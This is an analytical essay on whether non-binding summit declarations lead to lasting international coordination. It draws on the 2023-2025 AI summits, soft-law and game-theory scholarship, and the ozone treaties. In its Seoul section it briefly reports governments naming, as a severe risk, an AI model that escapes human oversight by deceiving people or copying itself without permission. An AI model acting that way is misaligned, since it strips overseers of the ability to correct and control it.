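# Do Non-Binding Summit Declarations Produce Durable International Coordination?

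## What is being asked, and the AI declarations of 2023 to 2025

A non-binding summit declaration is a text that governments publicly endorse at an international meeting without taking on a legal duty. Governments use these declarations when they cannot agree on a treaty or do not want one yet, and have done so on climate change, nuclear security and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris, each produced at least one. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at the first two and refused at the third, and some commentators now cite the three summits as proof that such pledges were too weak from the start to matter. The AI record is too short to judge that claim on its own, but governments have been signing declarations on other subjects for decades, and some of those developed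 into strict treaties while others came to nothing.

### Declarations, treaties and framework conventions

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. Whether a text is a treaty depends on the parties' intention, which lawyers infer mainly from the wording, and not on its title. Negotiators usually distinguish binding from non-binding texts by their verbs. Treaties use "shall" for what the parties must do, while *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve".

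Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to its terms either. Most treaties need ratification, in which a state formally accepts the treaty after getting any approval its constitution requires (in the United States, normally a two-thirds vote in the Senate). The treaty then enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It entered into force in 2005 but never bound the United States, which signed it and did not ratify it. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, mainly blames the absence of the United States for the protocol's failure to cap emissions. A declaration skips these steps, so any effect it has begins on the day of the summit. A later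 government can also drop it immediately, whereas a state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give notice and wait.

A treaty is legally binding, but no police force stands ready to enforce it. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and other states may respond with formal complaints, countermeasures or, where both sides accept the jurisdiction, a case before an international court. Breaking a declaration is not a legal wrong, though it may damage a state's reputation. Lawyers call non-binding commitments soft law, and they extend the term to binding rules that are vague or that no body interprets and applies, so a treaty can also be fairly soft. Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first legally binding treaty on the subject, but adds that it arguably amounts to minimum standards with few obligations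 and no robust system for reporting or enforcement.

The Council of Europe calls its text a framework convention. In the usual design, states first ratify a convention that contains aims, a schedule of meetings, some reporting duties and a procedure for making later agreements, but few numbers. They then negotiate protocols, which contain the numbers and dates. Each protocol is a separate treaty that needs its own ratifications, so a state can join the convention and stay out of the protocol. On climate, the United States belonged to the 1992 convention and kept its seat at the meetings, but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. The design appeals to states because they can start before they agree on how much each of them has to do. Defenders of summit declarations often picture an even looser first stage, in which a declaration prepares the way for the convention. When a promise without legal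 force becomes international or domestic law, the change is called hardening.

### Four yardsticks of durability

"Durable coordination" can mean several things, and a good deal of the quarrel over declarations comes from people measuring different ones. There are four yardsticks:

- whether the forum keeps its members;
- whether the signatories do what they promised;
- whether their behaviour changes from what it would have been anyway;
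- whether binding rules follow.

If twenty ministers promise to publish national AI strategies within a year and all of them do, but every strategy was already being printed when they signed, the declaration passes the test of promised acts but fails the test of changed behaviour. A declaration could also lead to a treaty but lose its most important member in the process. Membership is the easiest of the four tests to measure. Changed behaviour is the hardest, because it requires estimating what governments would have done without the declaration.

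### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories agreed that such models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, to develop "risk-based policies" at home, to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and to continue their discussions. Each government could adapt its policies to its own circumstances and laws. The signatories also encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

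The text sets no deadline and no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous, and it has no provision for monitoring. The only future date it gives is 2024, for the next meeting. It does not aim for a treaty. The signatories only note that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct might be relevant "where appropriate". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher writing in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, lists the ambitions of the summit series as firmer science on frontier risk, a venue where companies could present and improve their safety frameworks, and movement towards international cooperation on cross-border risks.

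A smaller group at Bletchley went further, with a commitment on testing models before deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Accounts of the summit sometimes confuse this commitment with the declaration. For example, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists China, Brazil, India and Indonesia as signatories to the testing commitment, but none of the four is on the UK government's list.

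The same ten countries and the European Union made up the leaders' group at Seoul on 21 May 2024. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all three texts that governments agreed there. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. In an annex, they stated a "shared ambition" to link these bodies in a network. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement the next day. The signatories included Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, but not Brazil, Ireland or China, which were. Companies made their own promises at the summit, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

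The ministers' statement contains the most specific promise that governments made in the series. They named two kinds of severe risk: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to get chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This gave governments a task and a date, but because they stated only an ambition to develop proposals, it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the promise.

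France, with India as co-chair, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and expanded the guest list. Over a thousand people from more than a hundred countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Attendance at Bletchley had been capped at a hundred. The final statement covers access to AI, open models, jobs, energy and sustainability. Its concrete items are a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on the labour market. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and took note of "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement omits the thresholds and any plan to work on them later, as the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Leaked*, its report on a draft from 30 January. The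 final text was substantively the same as that draft.

The copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, though other counts differ by one or two. China signed, but six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group had roughly doubled in size but lost the United Kingdom and the United States, which, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, host most of the leading companies. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. The series continued, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) reports that 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the next declaration, at New Delhi in 2026.

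### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The British government's stated objection was that the statement was too thin. The government gave its reasons on the day and repeated them five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Twycross also cited agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that Britain did sign in Paris.

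Not everyone believed the government's explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said it was hard to find what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington, but John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, thought the refusal came from strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. By contrast, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, suggested that the refusal could show a willingness to defend the work begun at Bletchley.

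The American reasons are harder to establish because the US government declined to give them, as the Law Gazette reported. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told the summit, in a recording that Shivaram (2025) played on American public radio. He spoke instead about opportunity and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. CSIS relays reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times story that they had demanded a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the story is accurate, they succeeded only in keeping out existential risk, since the final statement refers to both the environment and the UN General Assembly.

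### Two views of the same record

One argument that these pledges were always weak is that they won signatures by requiring little. Bennett, whom The Next Web asked about Bletchley in 2023, argued that the countries there would not have agreed to a text with any meaningful detail on regulation. If so, states signed because the declaration required nothing that they did not already intend to do, and the number of signatories is no evidence that it had any influence. There was also no penalty for breaking the promise. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme, counts the lack of a built-in penalty as an advantage because it attracts more participants. A critic could conclude from the same fact that the promise will last only as long as the interests behind it. Those interests changed in Washington with the election of November 2024. Three months later the new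 administration refused to sign the 2025 declaration, and the other governments let the work on thresholds drop out of the text without having to explain why.

Csernatoni adds that weak pledges can do harm. She calls the summits "pageantry" and fears that symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules, while voluntary norms let companies choose which guidelines to follow. After Paris, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called for an end to "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments". Perlo, with the climate talks in mind, urged governments to begin seriously discussing binding agreements at the next summit.

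Hardly any of the critics who might be cited for the view that the pledges could never have mattered hold it without reservation. Csernatoni also describes the Bletchley Declaration as "an important first step". Bennett thought it useful as a signal of willingness to cooperate. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, in comments to the Science Media Centre, welcomed it even though it fell short of binding arrangements. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and condemned the Paris draft as devoid of action on risk, told Transformer that there had been "historic progress" at Bletchley and Seoul.

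On the rival view, a declaration is a normal first stage, so its lack of binding force is not a fair complaint. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called it an important step forward, and Meyer (2023) reached much the same judgement in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo by some thirty researchers written shortly before the Paris summit. They argue that regular meetings turned talk into firm commitments. Because another meeting was always coming, governments at Seoul could get companies to promise risk management frameworks by Paris, and drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could then build on those commitments. They also warn that the focus of the series might drift, and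 they credit the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, partly to a clearly defined scope. A defender of declarations can therefore argue that the original purpose got lost at Paris because the hosts widened the subject, and that a lack of legal force had little to do with it.

Campos and Touzet cite the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy as a precedent. It brought together technical experts from both sides of the Cold War to share knowledge about civilian uses, and they say it helped produce a lasting international forum. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which rests on a treaty, opened in 1957. But governments were already negotiating its statute when the conference met, which complicates the claim that the conference helped produce it.

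Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in comments the university published at the time that the Bletchley summit would have been a success if it led to an adequate binding agreement, and a failure if all that remained was "a toothless and vague declaration". By that test, only the fourth yardstick counts, and how long to wait is left open. On climate, by Perlo's chronology, twenty years passed between the first big UN conference on the environment, at Stockholm in 1972, and the Earth Summit in Rio, and another five before Kyoto. Someone who calls the Bletchley Declaration a first stage needs to say how long that stage can last before it counts as a failure, and none of its defenders in 2023 did so.

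## What theory predicts for promises without legal force

Political scientists and lawyers have long studied why governments make promises that no court can enforce, and when governments keep them. Much of this work focuses on what a government would gain by breaking a promise and how soon other governments would find out. Scholars disagree about how often governments are tempted to break such promises, and the answer affects how much anyone should have expected of the Bletchley Declaration.

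### Why governments choose soft promises

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described three ways in which an agreement can be hard or soft: obligation (whether it legally binds the parties), precision (how exactly it states what they must do) and delegation (whether a third party such as a court interprets and applies it). Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt this scheme and treat hardness as a matter of degree. International trade law comes closest to the hard end, since its rules are binding and detailed and states can take disputes to a panel. The Bletchley Declaration is soft in all three ways, and the ministers' statement from Seoul is only slightly more precise.

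Abbott and Snidal expected governments to choose soft law when bargaining is difficult because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is hard, the subject is politically sensitive, or some states would gain much more than others. Most of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Governments also bargain longer and harder over a binding text, which is then harder to change. Shaffer and Pollack add that soft-law instruments are open to bodies that cannot join treaties, including government agencies and companies.

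Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, described informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Governments use treaties to make their promises more believable, because a treaty stakes the country's reputation on keeping them. Informal deals appeal to governments because they are more ambiguous and can be concluded quickly and quietly, then revised later. Governments use them even for serious matters, such as the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Summit declarations fit only part of this description, because governments sign them in front of the press and so stake some reputation on the promise. Vague wording limits that risk by making a breach hard to prove.

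Choosing a promise without legal force still looks odd to anyone who thinks of agreements as contracts. Large firms that have spent months negotiating normally want a contract they can enforce in court. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign an unenforceable contract with its major suppliers. Enforcement between states is already weak, so one might expect governments to use every available device to make their promises credible. Guzman, writing alone, calls it puzzling that they often omit them.

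Guzman and Meyer give several explanations for why states choose non-binding agreements. One, which they call loss avoidance, is that punishing a breach of a treaty creates a net loss. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, but when a state breaks a treaty, nobody gains the reputation it loses. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach would cause the parties a joint loss of 10, plus a reputational loss of 8 under a treaty or 1 under a declaration. If they expect a 15 per cent chance of a breach under the treaty and 20 per cent under the declaration, the declaration has the lower expected loss, at 0.20 × 11 = 2.2 compared with 0.15 × 18 = 2.7. But if the treaty cut the chance of a breach to 5 per cent, its expected loss would be only 0.9. The argument therefore favours a declaration only where legal force would prevent few breaches.

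Guzman and Meyer also expect governments to use soft law when they doubt that a current rule will suit future circumstances. A state can then depart from the rule to get it changed, with milder consequences than under a treaty, but the consequences are also milder for a state that departs for selfish reasons. AI changes fast enough to make this flexibility valuable, though outsiders may struggle to tell whether a state is trying to update a rule or evade it.

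Domestic campaigners usually demand binding agreements, but the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whose 2005 work Guzman and Meyer discuss, thought a non-binding text would often change behaviour more. A government that agrees to give up legal force can ask for something in return, such as a more demanding promise. Anyone who defends a declaration on these grounds has to identify the substance gained by making it non-binding. There was little at Bletchley, and the best candidate at Seoul is the plan to identify thresholds for severe risk.

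### When talk is enough

In some situations, nobody has a reason to break an agreement once it exists. Suppose two governments want to compare the results of their safety tests on AI models, but can do so only if both use the same reporting format. Government A prefers format 1 and government B prefers format 2. Each cell of the table shows what A gets, followed by what B gets.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
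|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two announce at a summit that they will use format 1, B gets 2 by keeping its word and 0 by breaking it. B would have preferred the other format, but it has no reason to switch alone. In game theory, this is a coordination game, and the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make is a focal point. A declaration can create a focal point as well as a treaty can. Without the declaration, the two might have chosen different formats and got nothing.

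Guzman and Meyer's examples include the choice of a host city for the Olympic Games. Several cities compete, but once the International Olympic Committee has chosen one, the losers do not stage rival games. Another example is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members inspect ships in a common way. Officials who know the subject can often settle such matters themselves, whereas in the United States a binding agreement must clear a State Department procedure that involves other agencies.

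The agreement lasts only as long as the payoffs favor it. If pressure from local companies made format 2 worth 4 to B whatever A did, B would switch and the declaration would not stop it. Guzman and Meyer note that governments may want a treaty as insurance when they suspect their incentives could change, or when they are unsure which kind of game they are in. Sharing test methods between AI safety institutes looks much like a coordination game, but holding back a profitable model does not.

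### When cheating pays

Now suppose that each government promises to delay the release of risky models until outsiders have tested them. Each would rather both waited than neither did, but would gain most if only the other waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard notation, let the reward when both keep the promise be R = 3, the temptation to cheat alone be T = 5, and the punishment when both cheat be P = 1. A government that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets 0.

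If they play once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both cheat and each gets 1. Signing a declaration first makes no difference unless it changes those payoffs.

Playing repeatedly can change the result. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the government is impatient or thinks that the arrangement may soon end. Suppose also that each side keeps its promise until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, which game theorists call the grim strategy. The two courses open to a government are then worth:

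- keeping the promise: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Two governments that care enough about the future can therefore hold each other to a promise without a court.

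This assumes that the other side sees the cheating at once and responds in the next round. If the cheater instead collects 5 for k rounds before anyone notices, cheating is worth 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) for the unnoticed rounds plus δᵏ/(1 − δ) for the later ones. Cooperating, which is worth 3/(1 − δ), is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so δᵏ must be at least 0.5, and δ at least 0.5^(1/k).

| Rounds of cheating before anyone responds (k) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
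|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If each round is a year, a government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.95 and would keep its promise even if cheating could go unseen for 13 years. If there is also a 20 per cent chance each year that an election or a crisis ends the arrangement, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the government would keep its promise only if the others would detect cheating within two years. Governments that expect their partners to change course therefore need quick verification more than governments in stable arrangements do.

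The formula suits harm that arrives late or is hard to trace, such as harm from a concealed weapons programme. When the damage is immediate, the victim can detect the cheating from the damage itself. In *Information and International Agreements*, which introduces a dataset of nearly 200 treaties, Raustiala (2010) writes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation.

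Legal force adds a penalty for cheating to the same calculation. If a state loses one point of reputation as soon as it breaks a treaty, cheating brings 4 instead of 5 in the first round, and the lowest δ that sustains cooperation falls from 0.5 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33. But a state loses no reputation over a breach that nobody sees. Turning a declaration into a treaty therefore adds little in this model if cheating stays hidden, and better verification can help even if the text remains non-binding.

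The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the terms of an arms treaty without being legally bound by it. President Carter signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration later announced that it would not seek ratification either, but Reagan said the United States would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer report that both sides did so for several years.

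Threats of this kind work less well in large groups. If one small country breaks a big environmental agreement, the others are unlikely to abandon it in response, because they would hurt themselves and each other. On human rights, Guzman and Meyer observe that a government that mistreats its own citizens will hardly care if others start mistreating theirs.

### What a good record of compliance proves

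In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubted that governments often calculate whether to cheat. They thought it impossible to test whether states generally keep their treaties or do so only when it suits them, since there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore assumed that states tend to comply, because they found that assumption more useful for improving treaties. They argued that officials follow existing rules because reconsidering them takes time and staff. Governments also help write the treaties they join, so the terms partly reflect their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law.

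Chayes and Chayes argued that states seldom fall short of their commitments deliberately. The wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack money or expertise, or the economic changes it promised may take years. For example, four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report consumption of certain ozone-depleting chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, assistance and patience. Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty could survive a good deal of non-compliance, as a speed limit survives drivers who exceed it by ten miles an hour.

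Arguments about why governments comply with treaties apply only in part to non-binding declarations. As with a treaty, officials may follow a declaration out of routine, and negotiating it may change how governments see their interests. But a declaration carries no sense of legal obligation, and its wording is usually more ambiguous than a treaty's.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but disputed what it proved. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and in a district without cuts. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched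 to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect members to break.

They measure difficulty by depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As agreements get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In their model of two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent, though the exact ceiling depends on the numbers they chose. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma above, if a more ambitious promise raises R from 3 to 4 but T from 5 to 9, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation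 rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

If states avoid deep agreements because they cannot enforce them, the agreements they do make will have excellent compliance records but will have changed state behavior very little. This selection effect is a particular problem for declarations, which have no formal enforcement and often leave each government to decide what it has promised.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II's limits without ratifying it, but Downs and colleagues calculate that those limits allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also note that under the old trade rules, a government accused of a violation could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

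The exceptions include the INF treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither had any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but suggest that these two look deeper than they were because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation fits START, signed in 1991, better than the INF treaty, signed in 1987. Downs and colleagues also admit that their argument "fizzles" if most regulatory problems are coordination games, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

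The two camps draw different lessons from the same case. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone could check, and discharges ran to at least three times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which kept it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the new rule was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost its operator some $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Both explanations fit the model, because visible tanks shortened the time cheating could go unseen and detention reduced what an owner could gain from it.

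More enforcement is not always better, though. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of individual contracts in which outside coercion seems to have weakened people's willingness to cooperate voluntarily. They explore whether the same could happen between states.

### When soft and hard law pull against each other

Shaffer and Pollack accept that a declaration can prepare the way for a treaty or fill in its details later, mainly where the powerful states agree. Where those states disagree, especially over who will bear the costs, they expect governments to use one set of rules to undermine another. A government that dislikes an existing treaty but lacks the support to replace it may promote a non-binding text that conflicts with it.

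Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. In such conflicts, soft law can lose the qualities that made it attractive. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes voluntary food standards, but since 1995 those standards have been a benchmark for national food laws under World Trade Organization rules. Governments therefore have reason to fight over a Codex text almost as they would over a treaty. Hard law can also become softer, because conflicting texts make its requirements less certain.

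A declaration can therefore help a government resist binding rules, which is worse than having no effect. Two non-binding texts can also compete. The 2025 Paris statement is at most a weak example, because it left out the thresholds from Seoul rather than setting a rule against them.

### Five conditions for a durable promise

These arguments suggest that a promise without legal force is more likely to last under five conditions: few parties are essential, their behaviour can be observed, compliance is not too burdensome, the parties meet repeatedly with deadlines, and they have leverage over outsiders. Theory does not establish how much each condition matters or whether a declaration needs all five.

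A declaration can have many signatories and still depend on two or three essential parties, meaning those without which it would probably collapse. In Guzman and Meyer's account, reciprocity works better among few states, because a threat to stop cooperating is more believable between two states than among a hundred. Downs and colleagues note that many deeply cooperative regimes have few members, and suggest leaving out states that would often have to cheat. They do not know whether governments must always choose between deep cooperation and wide membership. Chayes and Chayes are less worried about minor offenders, but they too think that a regime might collapse after an especially serious violation by a major player.

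Both camps support the case for promising observable behaviour, which rests on the calculation with k and on the tanker rules. Governments can make a promise easier to check by promising something different, as they did when they replaced a limit on discharges with a rule about tanks. But observation is not enough by itself. Downs and colleagues cite a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", for the point that exposure matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

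Both sides also support the condition that compliance be easy. Chayes and Chayes argue that states often fail because they lack money and expertise, so assistance can help them comply. Downs and colleagues argue that states gain less by cheating on a promise that demands less of them. But the easiest promise to keep is one that asks for nothing new, so the condition is useful only alongside an estimate of depth.

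Repeated meetings matter because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on a next round. Chayes and Chayes add that governments can begin with modest duties and raise them as they gain experience, which is how framework conventions with later protocols work. Deadlines also matter because a government that promises to act but gives no date can always say it has not finished yet, and the others have no clear point at which to respond. Doubt about whether the next meeting will take place weakens cooperation by lowering the discount factor, δ.

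The two-player game omits one condition, leverage over outsiders, because both of its players have made the promise. A state that stays outside can benefit from the others' restraint, and they cannot punish it by withdrawing cooperation it never depended on, so they need some other leverage. In 1989, when members of the treaty on trade in endangered species voted to ban the ivory trade, Japan had a legal right to opt out. Chayes and Chayes recount that the United States hinted at trade sanctions and the other members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban. This fits the theory of Downs and colleagues, who argue that what matters is how much the offender loses, and that a formal institution need not impose the loss. States with large markets or other resources that outsiders need usually hold this kind of leverage, so if they refuse to sign a declaration,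 its signatories have little of it.

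## The ozone treaties, 1977 to 2016

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could drift upwards and destroy it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of these chemicals, and they have since eliminated almost all of it. Velasco and colleagues held up the protocol as a model for the AI summits. It has an obvious weakness as a precedent for non-binding declarations, because governments took most of the important steps through binding agreements.

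| Year | Step | Binding? | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | World Plan of Action | No | Research, monitoring and a coordinating committee |
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Yes | General duties, reports and regular meetings |
| 1985 | Resolution on a CFC protocol | No | A workshop, more talks and a conference, if possible in 1987 |
| 1986 | Workshops in Rome and Leesburg | No | Nothing; experts compared possible controls |
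| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Yes | A 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998–99 |
| 1989 | Helsinki Declaration | No | An end to CFCs by 2000 |
| 1990 | London amendments | Yes | An end to CFCs by 2000, and a fund for poorer countries |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Yes | Cuts of 80 to 85 per cent in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs |

Only the 1977 plan and the Helsinki Declaration are clear examples of non-binding commitments. The 1985 resolution was also non-binding, but governments adopted it alongside a treaty with its own secretariat and meetings, so its effect is hard to isolate.

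### From a research plan to a protocol

In March 1977 representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted a 21-point research programme, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. They divided the work among UN agencies, so that meteorologists would measure ozone and sunlight while health officials collected figures on skin cancer. The text, in the UN Environment Programme's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981), also includes plans to gather data on CFC production and to study what controls would cost, but no promise to cut anything. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) notes that the meeting did not discuss emission controls.

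The plan worked reasonably well as a forum. Its coordinating committee held its fifth session in 1981, and governments cited the plan in the preamble to the Vienna Convention. But there is little sign that it changed anyone's use of CFCs. The United States and some Nordic countries banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s, but under their own laws. In 1980 UNEP's Governing Council went further than the plan and recommended that governments reduce their use of the two main CFCs (recalled in UNEP 1981). This recommendation was also non-binding, and by 1986 worldwide emissions were rising substantially.

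Thirty-six states took part in the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention, printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), requires its members to take "appropriate measures", according to their means, against harm to the ozone layer, but it does not limit any chemical. Its more specific duties concern research, reports on national measures, and a first conference of the parties within a year of entry into force. Negotiators later used the same design for the climate convention.

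A working group had also been drafting a protocol on CFCs but could not finish it in time. In a separate resolution, the conference asked UNEP to arrange a workshop, reconvene the negotiators and call a diplomatic conference, "if possible in 1987". It also urged all states to control their CFC emissions in the meantime "to the maximum extent practicable". *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on American negotiator Richard Benedick's book of the same name, describes the resolution as the springboard to Montreal. The United States and its allies introduced it at the last moment. European industry opposed it, and many other governments showed little enthusiasm.

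The workshops took place in 1986 and the conference in September 1987, as scheduled. The non-binding resolution, which set a date and named an organiser, therefore seems to have kept the talks moving. But governments had begun those talks before Vienna, and the resolution's request to control emissions in the meantime had no visible effect.

The first workshop took place in Rome in May 1986, and the second at Leesburg, Virginia, in September. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), Benedick chaired the Leesburg meeting and told the experts, from 26 countries, that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. This helped because the main parties had been deadlocked. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and the United States and its allies wanted a ban on aerosols, so each side was recommending the policy it already had. One paper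 at Leesburg calculated that neither approach would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Another estimated that adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap would reduce ozone loss in 2100 only from 4 per cent to 3 per cent.

Industry representatives attended too, and The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits the workshop with helping to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. Two weeks after the workshop, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, circulated a statement saying that it saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but acknowledging that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times those levels. The timing fits the Journal's account, but DuPont's stated reason was the models, which scientists would have built without the workshop.

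Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent and finally by half. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after its adoption.

### What Helsinki added to London

The protocol's members held their first meeting in Helsinki in May 1989. In UNEP's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989), the governments present, including some that had not joined the protocol, agreed to phase out CFCs "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". They also agreed to phase out halons, the related chemicals in fire extinguishers, as soon as feasible, and to seek "appropriate funding mechanisms" for developing countries. The members' formal decision, UNEP's *Decision I/15*, was only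 to "take note" of the declaration. Thirteen months later, in London, they added the 2000 deadline to the protocol and created a fund.

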